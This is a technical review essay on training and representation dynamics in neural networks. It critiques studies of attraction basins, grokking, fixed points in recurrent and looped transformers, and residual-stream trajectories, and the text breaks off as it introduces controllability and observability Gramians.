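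The class differences may have a simpler explanation. Lin and colleagues observe that strong noise drives all images towards the same few regions. If the network happens to label images in those regions "2", twos will keep their label under noise no matter how distinct they are from other digits. Classifying images of pure noise would test this.

### Is it a basin?

In dynamical systems theory, a basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to the same attractor when a rule is applied repeatedly. Lin and colleagues take the term from Hopfield-type networks, which keep updating their state until a noisy copy of a stored pattern has turned back into the pattern. A feedforward classifier applies each layer only once. It never turns a noisy image of a five back into the original, and the final activations for the two images need not be close as long as the label is the same. "Noise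 tolerance" would therefore be a more accurate term than "attraction basin".

Under this definition, the basin of a correctly classified five consists of the perturbations that leave its label as "five". Adding them to the image gives all the images that the network labels "five", so every correctly classified five shares the same region. A test image of a five therefore lies in the basin of a training five exactly when the network labels both "five". This makes the claim that test accuracy rises because test images enter the basins of training images true by definition, so any explanation has to come from the measured size of the basins.

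This basin size differs from the classification margin, which is the distance from a sample to the nearest point where the label changes. In a linear classifier with two classes, Gaussian noise of amplitude $\nu$ carries a sample at distance $d$ from the boundary across it with probability $\Phi(-d/\nu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\nu=d$ this probability is only 16%, even though the noise vector for an image of 784 pixels is about $\sqrt{784}=28$ times as long as $d$, because nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst direction, in which a perturbation of length $d$ is enough to reach the boundary. A network can therefore have a large basin and still misclassify a sample after a tiny, well-chosen change.

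Moreover, noise in this example never moves more than half of the samples across, so accuracy never falls to 50% and the basin has no finite size. The 50% threshold works on MNIST because guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. Basin sizes are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of classes.

The idea of a weight basin resembles an older one, that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Flatness in the weights is linked to robustness in the inputs, because changing the first layer's weights by $\delta W$ has the same effect on a sample as changing the sample by $\delta x$ if $\delta W\,x = W\,\delta x$. Lin and colleagues distinguish their measure from flatness on two grounds: flatness describes very small changes, whereas a basin extends to the point of failure, and they report that the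 two basins can vary independently.

Their depth result is weak evidence that the weight and sample basins are independent, since deeper networks receive more weight noise but no more image noise. The learning-rate result is stronger evidence, because the depth stays fixed and the weight basin keeps growing after the sample basin has passed its maximum. The weight basin also has an advantage over the usual measures of flatness. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's doesn't change the function of a ReLU network without biases, but it can make the minimum look sharper or flatter. Scaling the noise to each weight matrix's spread avoids this problem.

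### Grokking that depends on batch normalisation

Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers that learned arithmetic and similar tasks. In the 23-layer network of Lin and colleagues, training accuracy was already high while test accuracy was still at chance level. Test accuracy then rose suddenly.

This network uses batch normalisation. In training mode, it rescales activations using the mean and spread of the current batch of images. In evaluation mode, it uses averages stored over earlier batches, with each new batch contributing 10% to the stored value. Lin and colleagues argue that the network changes so much between two learning phases that the stored averages no longer fit it. When they evaluated the test images with the current batch's statistics instead, the delay disappeared.

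Switching between training and evaluation mode changes no weights, so the weights that gave chance accuracy could already classify the test images. The averages became accurate only later. Lin and colleagues show their training images only in training mode, and running them in evaluation mode as well would settle the matter. If training accuracy also drops to chance, the gap between training and test accuracy has nothing to do with whether the network has seen an image before.

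Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, ran this check on a different network, which predicts the consequences of actions in a simulated pair of rooms. The validation loss had suggested that training was failing. Scoring one fixed set of weights in all four combinations gave these losses:

| Data | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 4.60 | 0.015 |
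| Training | 4.55 | 0.015 |

The loss depends on the mode and hardly at all on the data. Singh then recomputed the stored averages using 100 to 200 batches of training data, and the held-out loss in evaluation mode fell from 4.60 to 0.009. This repair is cleaner than switching to training mode because it uses no statistics from the test data. The result comes from a single training run, but the mechanism is clear. The weights were still changing, so the stored averages didn't match the current activations, and one layer's stored variance was so close to zero that dividing by its square root magnified the mismatch.

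Fast-moving weights can't fully explain the delay in Lin and colleagues' ten-layer networks, because it appeared at a learning rate of 0.03 but not at 0.37. This fits their proposal that a change of learning phase is also necessary. But the values from before the change fade quickly, making up less than 1% of the average after 50 batches. The delay looks longer in epochs (passes through the training set) because, with batches of 30,000 images, an epoch has only two steps.

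Lin and colleagues conclude that the usual account, which *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) summarises as memorisation followed by delayed generalisation, does not explain grokking in deep networks. That is probably right for the networks they trained, but those networks had already generalised, so they don't show the delayed generalisation that the usual account is about. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, left batch normalisation out of their main experiments and still found a delayed rise in accuracy, in their case on adversarial images. When they added batch normalisation, this rise did not occur or came much later. The transformer that researchers have reverse-engineered doesn't use batch normalisation either.

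Grokking may also be uncommon in deep networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had so far failed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against calling every late improvement in a validation curve grokking, and recommends reporting continuous quantities such as loss, margins and weight norms alongside accuracy. Basin size would be a reasonable addition.

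### The small network with large initial weights

The network with large initial weights, whose RPDs went from flat to steep and back, is harder to dismiss as a case of grokking. The experiment comes from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), in which the initial weights of a 784–200–200–10 ReLU network were multiplied by a constant, 9 in one set of runs, before training on 1,000 MNIST images. The network soon fitted the training images, but its test accuracy improved much later.

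Liu and colleagues explain the delay by the weight norm, the length of the vector of all weights. Training loss can be low at any norm above a critical value $w_c$, while test loss is low only near $w_c$. A network that starts at a larger norm $w_0$ fits the training data and then stays put until weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, has brought the norm down. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, this takes about

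$$t \approx \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$$

steps. For a norm nine times too large, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1, the formula gives about 22,000 steps. Liu and colleagues confirmed the inverse relation between delay and weight decay on this network for decays between roughly 0.1 and 1. With very low weight decay, the network generalised sooner than predicted.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and tracked the sample and weight basins. After training accuracy had reached nearly 100%, the average sample basin was still about 0.01. When test accuracy jumped, both basins expanded abruptly and the sample basin passed 0.1. They estimate that test images deviate from training images by about 0.1, and infer that the test images were inside the basins only after the jump. With further training, the weight basin began to fluctuate strongly and test accuracy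 slowly fell, which they take as a reason to stop training early.

The agreement between the two figures of 0.1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because two handwritten fives differ by shifted and bent strokes, and the network may be far more or far less sensitive to such changes than to random noise. In the linear example above, a displacement straight towards the boundary had the same effect as noise 28 times its length. A better test would add real differences between images of the same digit.

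A linear model helps to show what the large initial weights do. Suppose that it has more weights than training samples, and let $w_\perp$ be the part of the weight vector that is perpendicular to every training input. This part has no influence on the training outputs, so the error gradient never changes it. Only weight decay does:

$$w_\perp(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^t\,w_\perp(0).$$

Test inputs usually aren't perpendicular to $w_\perp$, so the test error can stay high until this random remainder has decayed. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, gives bounds on the delay, and shows that the right training settings can remove it. Lin and colleagues call a sharp change of learning phase a key prerequisite for grokking, and explain grokking in the small network by a change from mostly NPT to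 mostly OPT. But a linear model can grok even though it can't fold its inputs.

Leftover initial weights may also distort the basin measurement. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are black in all 1,000 training images. The weights from these pixels get no gradient because their input is always zero, so they keep their large random values until weight decay shrinks them. Test images are mostly black there too, so these weights do little harm to test accuracy. Gaussian noise, however, makes these pixels nonzero, and the weights then carry the noise into the network. Some of the growth from 0.01 to 0.1 might therefore come from the decay of weights that hardly affected the test images. Restricting the noise to pixels that vary in the training set would remove this effect.

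Humayun and colleagues studied almost the same network with other measures. They attacked the test images with small adversarial changes and counted how many neurons switch on or off close to a sample. For the count, they placed 50 points around the sample, 0.005 away along 25 random perpendicular directions, and looked for neurons whose local field changed sign among the points. Late in training, the count fell around the training images, where the network became more nearly linear, and the switching points gathered near the decision boundary. This is consistent with expanding basins.

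The timing fits this explanation less well. Accuracy on clean and attacked images both rose late when the initial weights were eight times the standard size. With standard initial weights, accuracy on clean test images rose early, but accuracy on attacked images rose only after about 10,000 steps. Robustness around the samples can therefore increase long after a network has generalised. If the basins behave in the same way, their growth accompanies the jump in Lin and colleagues' experiment but does not cause it. Measuring the basins in the network with standard initial weights would test whether they do.

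### The circuit for modular addition

The best-understood case of grokking is a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered the training pairs correctly, but took around 10,000 epochs to do the same for the others.

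Sample basins can't explain generalisation on this task. The inputs are separate symbols, and 3 + 5 and 3 + 6 have different answers, so tolerating small changes in the input doesn't help the network answer an unseen pair. The network needs a rule that works for all pairs.

Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock with 113 marks. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the remainder comes out automatically because a full turn leads back to the start. For example, 100 + 50 makes 150 marks, which is one full turn and 37 marks. The network uses several such circles at once, each with its own frequency $k$. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into sines and cosines, the attention and MLP layers combine them into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score close to

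$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k \in \{14, 35, 41, 42, 52\},$$

with positive weights $\alpha_k$. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer. With equal weights of 1, the sum is 5 there and about −2 one step away. A single circle with $k=1$ would barely separate neighbours, whose cosines would be 1 and 0.998.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and ablations support it. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Each frequency reaches the output through two directions in the space of MLP activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine. When Nanda and colleagues removed these ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing (4.73).

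They could then follow the circuit as it formed, with two measures based on the same ablations. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when these frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the circuit was replacing the memorised answers, but the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly dropped.

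These measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so they describe training only in retrospect, and Nanda and colleagues say the measures can't predict when the jump will come. The measures also need adapting for other tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the network's concentration on a few frequencies tracks grokking in modular addition, but that multiplication requires a different Fourier measure. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that even for addition, a change of training settings can produce a different circuit, and that MLPs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while transformers use far fewer.

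### The length of the delay

The circuit explains why the finished network gives correct answers for pairs it wasn't trained on, and why slow changes inside it can end in a sudden jump. It doesn't explain why the process takes 10,000 epochs rather than 1,000. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes this criticism of circuit studies in general and proposes a law based on weight norms.

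Liu and colleagues have strong evidence that the norm matters here too. In the same modular-addition transformer, the delay was inversely proportional to weight decay over about two orders of magnitude. When they reduced the initial weights and held the norm constant during training, training and test accuracy rose almost together. They thus intervened on the supposed cause, which Lin and colleagues did not do for the basins. The result is compatible with the circuit account, in which weight decay also drives the change. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fitted a contraction rate to each training run and found that faster contraction went with a shorter delay (a correlation of −0.81). The correlation covers 20 of 30 runs, because the others fitted the model poorly or did not grok in time.

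The role of weight decay is still in dispute. Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked only with some form of regularisation, but *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives grokking without weight decay in a model simple enough to solve. In *Grokking Explained* (2025), Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues produce grokking by making the training data differ in distribution from the test data, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking as a race between memorisation and generalisation. These proposals may all be right about different networks. *Statistical Vignettes* points out that the delay can have different causes even when the learning curves look similar, and the stale averages in the 23-layer network are an extreme case.

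The basins explain less than either the norm or the circuit. They show that the small network tolerates more noise in its training images at about the time test accuracy jumps. Measuring them would still be useful in a network whose circuits nobody has found, because the measurement needs neither test data nor a known algorithm. But the measure should first pass a test where the answer is known.

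*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) comes close to such a test. It runs modular-addition networks repeatedly with random neurons switched off and proposes the variation in test accuracy between runs as an indicator of grokking. The weight basin could be measured just as easily on the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where the timing of each training phase is known. If the basin starts to grow at epoch 1,400, it tracks the formation of the circuit. If it grows only after epoch 9,400, it tracks the removal of the memorised answers and would have given no warning of the jump in test accuracy.

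## Trajectories, fixed points and stability across layers and time

A recurrent network, unlike a feedforward classifier, applies the same rule repeatedly, so basins, fixed points and attractors keep their exact meaning. Researchers have used these concepts to work out how recurrent networks solve their tasks, and their success has encouraged others to try the same with transformers.

### Fixed points in recurrent networks

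Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, analyse networks that run in continuous time:

$$\dot x_i = -x_i + \sum_k J_{ik}\tanh(x_k) + \sum_k B_{ik}u_k.$$

Here $x_i$ is the state of neuron $i$, $J_{ik}$ the weight from neuron $k$ to neuron $i$, and $B_{ik}$ the weight from input $u_k$. Each state moves towards the neuron's current weighted input. If we write the right-hand side as $F(x)$, a fixed point is a state with $F(x)=0$. A network in that state stays there as long as its input doesn't change.

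Stable fixed points are easy to find, since the network settles into them if left alone. Unstable ones require another method because the network moves away from them. Sussillo and Barak search for both kinds by minimising

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2,$$

which is half the squared speed of the state. They run the network on its task, pick many states from these runs as starting points, and move each one downhill on $q$. If $q$ reaches zero, they have found a fixed point. If $q$ is small but not zero, they have found a slow point, which may act like a fixed point for as long as the task lasts.

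They then compute the Jacobian of $F$ at each point. Close to a fixed point $x^*$, a small displacement $\delta$ changes at the rate $\dot\delta = F'(x^*)\,\delta$. The displacement shrinks along directions where the Jacobian has a negative eigenvalue and grows along those where it has a positive one. Along a direction with an eigenvalue near zero, the state stays where an input has pushed it, so that direction can serve as memory. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and indicate rotation at a frequency given by the imaginary part.

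A system with two variables shows all the steps:

$$\dot x_1 = (1-x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = \tfrac12 x_1 - x_2.$$

It has fixed points at $(1, \tfrac12)$, $(-1, -\tfrac12)$ and $(0, 0)$. At the two outer points both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors. At the origin the eigenvalues are 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. States approach it along one direction and move away along another, towards one of the two attractors.

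Sussillo and Barak tested the method on a memory task whose solution they already partly knew. A network of 1,000 neurons had three inputs and three outputs. Each output had to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input and ignore the other two. Three bits have eight combinations, so the network needed eight states it could hold between pulses. The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

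The task does not require the saddles, so Sussillo and Barak tested their role by raising the strength of one pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. Stronger pulses carried the state closer to a saddle, until it passed the saddle and settled into the new memory. The saddle thus acts as the threshold for flipping the bit.

In another test, a network of 200 neurons received a constant input and had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies. Each input created a different fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. In all 51 cases, the imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency. The test was demanding because the state circles far from the fixed point, where a linear approximation could easily have failed.

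Slow points matter when a network has to remember continuous values. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 neurons to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two numbers. The network stored them on a plane of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero. Only two true fixed points organised the drift along this plane, but the drift was so slow that it hardly mattered during a trial of about 30 seconds. To test this explanation, Sussillo and Barak replaced the network with a series of linear systems, each taken from the nearest slow point. The replacement closely followed the network when a new pulse arrived, with a mean squared error of 0.0067 for the newest value and 0.074 for the older one.

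A network that stores a single number can use a line instead of a plane. Fernando and Guitchounts cite a 2019 study by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, who found line attractor dynamics in recurrent networks that classify the sentiment of a text. A line suits this task because the position along it can represent the running balance of positive and negative words.

All these analyses use linear approximations around single points. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends them with curved surfaces that attract the network's state and are tangent, at a fixed point, to directions given by the linear approximation. The motion on such a surface serves as a small nonlinear model of the whole network.

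### Depth as time

An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat a rule, but its residual update $h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+f_\ell(h_\ell)$ looks like Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. To follow $dh/dt=f(h,t)$, Euler's method takes steps of size $\Delta$:

$$h(t+\Delta) \approx h(t)+\Delta\,f(h(t),t).$$

A residual layer is such a step with $\Delta=1$, so one can regard the network as approximating a continuous flow, with depth as time.

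The analogy between layers and a differential equation becomes less accurate as the steps get larger. The equation $dh/dt=-kh$ describes a smooth decay to zero, and one Euler step of size 1 multiplies $h$ by $1-k$. For $k=0.1$ this gives 0.90, close to the exact factor of 0.905. For $k=1.5$ the factor is −0.5, so the state changes sign at every step as it shrinks. For $k=2.5$ it is −1.5, so the state grows without bound. The fixed point at zero is stable in the continuous equation in all three cases, but it is unstable in the layered version when $k=2.5$. Analysing a transformer as a differential equation therefore requires checking how large its updates are.

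Finite-time Lyapunov exponents measure stability without this assumption. They describe how much a small perturbation grows or shrinks per layer. For a network with layer Jacobians $J_1,\dots,J_L$, the exponents are

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{L}\,\ln\,\sigma_i\!\left(J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_1\right),$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the whole network stretches or shrinks perturbations along a set of perpendicular input directions. The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit for infinitely many steps, which a network of fixed depth doesn't have. A positive exponent means that perturbations along its direction grow, and a negative one means that they shrink.

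A simple example is a chain of five layers with one neuron each, in which every neuron applies $\tanh(2x)$ to its input. The sign of the output sorts inputs into two classes, with the boundary at zero. At the boundary, each layer doubles a small perturbation, so the exponent is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. At an input of 1, the tanh functions are nearly flat and the exponent is about −1.83. In this example, the exponent is highest where the network switches between classes. One can look for similar regions of high exponent in larger classifiers by mapping the largest exponent over the inputs.

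However, a high exponent only shows that the output is sensitive. A change in the sensitive direction may shift the scores of all classes together without changing the label. The largest exponent also describes the most sensitive direction, whereas the size of an attraction basin depends on random noise.

Both descriptions treat the network's state as a single point, but in a transformer the tokens influence each other. Fernando and Guitchounts and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* both cite work by Borjan Geshkovski and colleagues, who model tokens as particles that interact through attention and gather into clusters as depth increases.

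Two tokens are enough to show why they might cluster. Place them on a circle at an angle $\theta$ to each other, set all weight matrices to the identity, and let attention pull each token towards the attention-weighted average of both. The angle then changes as

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\frac{2\sin\theta}{1+e^{\beta(1-\cos\theta)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. The right-hand side is negative at every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, so the tokens approach each other until they coincide. If the matrix that determines what attention passes on has the opposite sign, they move apart. A trained transformer has different matrices in every layer, and its MLPs move each token separately, so this model describes a tendency of attention rather than the path of a real token.

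Averaging also has consequences when the tokens are a time series. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) train single-layer transformers to predict physical systems. Attention weights are never negative and sum to one, so a single head without an MLP can't give some past values a positive coefficient and others a negative one. Many oscillations require both signs. For example, a slow sine wave follows the rule $x_{t+1}=2\cos(\omega)\,x_t-x_{t-1}$. Duthé and colleagues find that the network smooths such signals too much, a failure that an analysis of the dynamics can predict from the architecture alone. For nonlinear systems with hidden variables, attention plus an MLP did better, because attention could combine past observations into an estimate of the missing state.

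### The residual stream of Llama 3.1

Fernando and Guitchounts applied the dynamical approach to a full-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B, recording its residual stream for 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For each coordinate of the stream, they measured the correlation across passages between its values in successive snapshots. Most coordinates had correlations above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. Attention changed the stream less than the MLPs did, and the changes between snapshots grew larger with depth, especially in the last third of the model.

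The stream is a running sum, so successive snapshots share most of their content and high correlations are to be expected. They surprised Fernando and Guitchounts because the coordinates of the stream have no special status. But even if an update were uncorrelated with a coordinate's current value and its standard deviation across passages were three quarters as large, the correlation between the old and new values would be $1/\sqrt{1+0.75^2}=0.8$.

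They also report that the mutual information between successive snapshots, a measure of how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other, fell sharply in the early layers while the correlations rose. They interpret this as a transformation of the representation. For normally distributed values, mutual information rises with correlation, so the reported fall would require a change in the nonlinear part of the relationship. The fall may also be an artefact, because the formula as printed adds up probability densities without multiplying them by the area of each grid cell. This omission makes the result fall when activations get larger, as they do with depth.

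They plotted each coordinate's value against its gradient, meaning its rate of change from snapshot to snapshot, and counted the full turns the path made. The average was 10.74 turns over the 64 snapshots, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They say the paths resemble unstable periodic orbits.

However, any fluctuating sequence goes round in such a plot, because its value rises while the gradient is positive and falls while it is negative. A random walk of 64 points, with independent normal steps and gradients computed by central differences, should make about 11 turns. The shuffled control doesn't rule out a random walk. If each value keeps its original gradient when the order changes, shuffling destroys a random walk's rotation too. The count of 10.74 is therefore expected even if successive updates to a coordinate are unrelated, so it isn't evidence of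 periodic orbits.

The perturbation test is more informative because it intervenes on the model. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid, typically of 10 × 10 points, over the plane spanned by the two directions in which the recorded states varied most. They ran a single sentence ("I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.") and, at a chosen layer, replaced its state with a point from the grid. After replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the later states stayed fairly close to the original trajectory. Replacements at layer 0 often led far away from it, and those at layer 31 had even more drastic effects. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the stream tends to correct itself, "akin to a pseudo-attractor".

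In their summary, Fernando and Guitchounts attribute this behaviour to the lower layers, although recovery was best in the middle of the model. At layer 31, almost no layers remain for recovery, so a failure there provides little evidence about stability. The replacement is also drastic, because it erases any information from the sentence in the other 4,094 directions. They acknowledge that smaller changes might have a different effect.

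Another difficulty is that a displacement in the residual stream remains in the sum unless later layers write its opposite. But the steps grow longer with depth, so two trajectories can seem to converge on a plot only because both have moved much further than the distance between them. Measuring that distance in all 4,096 dimensions, for small displacements and many sentences, would show whether it shrinks. The Lyapunov exponents from the chosen layer onwards would provide an independent check.

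### When the layers repeat

Even a shrinking distance wouldn't make the trajectory's end an attractor in the strict sense, because a network has a limited number of layers, and a layer with different weights can move a state that seems settled. In the chain of tanh neurons, all layers have the same weight, so with enough of them every positive input would approach 0.958 and every negative input −0.958. These two values are attractors of the repeated rule. But an input of 0.01 has only reached 0.31 after five layers, and a sixth layer with the weight −2 would reverse the sign of every state.

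Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, remove this objection. They pass the residual stream through the same block of layers several times, so adding loops adds computation without adding weights. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined four such models on 256 school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 loops and measured how far the state after each loop was from the last one. The states settled quickly in three of the models (Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama that others had converted into a looped model) but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro.

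In the three stable models, the state still changes from layer to layer within each loop. If the whole block maps a state $X$ to itself, then the state after each layer also recurs in every loop. The trajectory is therefore a closed cycle with a separate fixed point for each layer. Blayney and colleagues prove that the attention patterns must settle along with the states, and they observe this in the models.

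The usual explanation for the stability is input injection, which feeds the original input into the block again at every loop. Ignoring the nonlinear part, the state then follows

$$x_{t+1} = A\,x_t + B\,e,$$

where $e$ is the embedded input. Because this is a step-by-step rule, the condition for stability differs from that of the continuous recurrent networks: all eigenvalues of $A$ must have a magnitude below 1. The largest magnitude is the spectral radius $\rho(A)$. Without injection, $A$ is the identity matrix and $\rho=1$, so the linear part never forgets a perturbation. For three models converted from ordinary transformers, Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52. At 0.5, ten loops reduce a perturbation to about a thousandth of its size.

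Injection also explains how a stable loop can be useful. It gives every question its own fixed point, much as every input to the sine-wave network created its own. A block that drew every state to the same fixed point regardless of the input would erase the information about the question.

Blayney and colleagues then varied the supposed cause directly by training small versions of Parcae in which a single number $\rho$ replaced $A$. They set $\rho$ to values from 0.25 to 1 and trained with 8 loops on average and never more than 16. With $\rho=0.25$, predictions stayed equally good far beyond 16 loops, but with $\rho=1$ the state kept growing and predictions got worse outside the training range. This experiment is much stronger evidence than a correlation between stability and performance across models that differ in many other ways.

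Stability in the linear part isn't enough, though. In tests with untrained 12-layer models, injection stabilised most designs but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps. The linear equation doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn-0125, which normalise the residual stream itself.

These tests also showed that a high cosine similarity can be mistaken for convergence. In one design without injection, the first layer's state grew without limit, and each update became too small relative to the state to change its direction. The state therefore had a high cosine similarity to its approximate fixed point without having converged. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama, the cosine similarity between successive snapshots rises with depth while the activations grow. Growth could have a similar effect there, so the rise can't count as a sign of convergence.

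It is unclear whether reaching a fixed point helps with reasoning. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether convergence is desirable or restrictive, and the survey *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) finds mixed evidence that looped models carry out a literal chain of thought in their hidden states. Once a loop has reached its fixed point, further iterations compute nothing new, so running it for longer neither helps nor hurts.

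### What motion leaves out

Plots of speed, angle or rotation describe how a state moves but not where it is. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tests how much this omission matters by comparing small detectors that use the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to pick the correct answer to a question from several candidates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, a detector given only the displacements $h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$ picked the right answer 62.2% of the time, while a linear classifier given a single state from the middle of the network did so 68.6% of the time.

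Position also reveals how an answer is worded, so a detector can learn to rely on wording and then fail on other questions. The study therefore added two restricted descriptions of position to the displacements. One assigns the state to one of 128 regions, and the other records its direction, but not its length, at six layers. The combined detector reached 74.2% on ARC-Challenge. On seven other, unseen sets of questions, it averaged 75.2%, compared with 63.2% for displacements alone and 64.1% for the linear classifier.

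The study concludes that motion under-determines the computation. Taken literally, this is too strong for a complete list of displacements, which lacks only the token's starting vector. The lower accuracy therefore depends partly on how well a detector combines the displacements, although a detector four times as wide did not close the gap. The conclusion is safer for summaries such as step length or the angle between steps, which discard position. None of these detectors shows which information the model uses, because the study didn't alter the activations and observe the answers.

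### Oscillation across tokens

*The Geometry of Thought* reports that reasoning trajectories zigzag. It tracks the final-layer state $h_t$ from token to token in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, as they reason about law, science, code and mathematics. Coherence, the average cosine of the angle between successive steps $h_{t+1}-h_t$, was between −0.42 and −0.40 for all eight combinations of model and subject. The study treats this as a universal property of transformer reasoning and suggests that attention and the MLPs pull in opposite directions.

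The baseline matters here. The study takes zero to indicate a random walk, but the state at the final layer isn't a sum of earlier states at that layer, so a random walk is the wrong comparison. Imagine instead that the states at successive tokens are unrelated points. If one point happens to lie far from the average, the step towards it leads outwards and the next step usually leads back. In many dimensions the expected coherence is then −0.5. If neighbouring states have a correlation $r$ that fades as $r^2, r^3$ and so on with distance, the expected coherence is

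$$-\frac{1-r}{2},$$

which equals −0.4 for $r=0.2$. A weak similarity between the final states of neighbouring tokens would therefore produce the reported constant, and such states may well differ a lot, because the model uses them to predict different words. Shuffling the tokens of each text would show how far the observed value departs from that of unrelated points.

The proposed mechanism doesn't match the measurement either, because attention and MLPs alternate from layer to layer, whereas the coherence compares tokens at one layer. The zigzag therefore doesn't contradict the self-correction that Fernando and Guitchounts describe, since they follow a single token through the layers.

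The study's other main result is that, for legal questions, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one. The study interprets this as legal reasoning becoming simpler, but it computes the number from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the number describes how the models represent the questions. The value is also 501 for mathematics in both models, which suggests that the procedure imposes an upper limit.

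Measures borrowed from other fields need the same care when time means training epochs. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (La, Ugail and colleagues, 2026) applies measures from brain-signal research to image classifiers during training. Its integration score, which rewards a certain kind of long-range correlation over epochs, was far higher for networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has 10 image classes, than for those trained on the harder CIFAR-100. But La and colleagues trained no architecture on both datasets, and the CIFAR-100 runs lasted about twice as long. The score also peaks at a value that earlier work took from recordings of waking brains, and the separation disappeared when they moved that peak to a lower value. They describe the work as exploratory and ran each configuration once.

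### What a trajectory adds to a circuit

The memory network shows most clearly what fixed-point analysis contributes. The fixed points reveal where the eight memories are, which a diagram of the network's 1,000 randomly connected neurons would not. Together with the saddles, they can also be used to predict how strong a pulse must be to flip a bit. This explanation meets circuit researchers' standard because it makes predictions about interventions, which Sussillo and Barak tested. But it attributes the memories to the network as a whole, so finding out which neurons maintain a memory would still require examining the weights or silencing neurons.

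In looped transformers, stability analysis can help determine which loops a circuit finding applies to. Once a model has reached its cycle, each layer receives the same state and has the same attention pattern in every loop. A circuit found in one of these loops should therefore hold in all later ones, so researchers don't need to search each loop separately. They can't assume this for Ouro, whose attention patterns are similar over the first eight loops but drift when the model runs beyond its training range.

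Trajectory measures have not yet been shown to do something comparable for ordinary transformers. The induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, is a suitable test because researchers know which attention heads form it and which layers they are in. One could slightly perturb the earlier head's output on a text with a repeated pattern and on a text without one. If the Lyapunov exponents are informative about computation, the perturbation should grow at the later head's layer, and only on the text with the repeated pattern.

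## Controllability and observability as measures of neuron importance

A Lyapunov exponent describes how strongly a network amplifies a small change, but not which neurons pass the change on. Control engineers split this problem into controllability, which is how strongly the input can affect a part of a system, and observability, which is how strongly that part can affect the output. An important neuron should have both, because it must respond to the input and affect the output to pass a change from one to the other.

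### Gramians and Hankel singular values

The standard definitions apply to a linear system with state $h$, input $u$ and output $y$:

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B u_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t.$$

Two matrices, the controllability Gramian $P$ and the observability Gramian $Q$, add up the effects over time:

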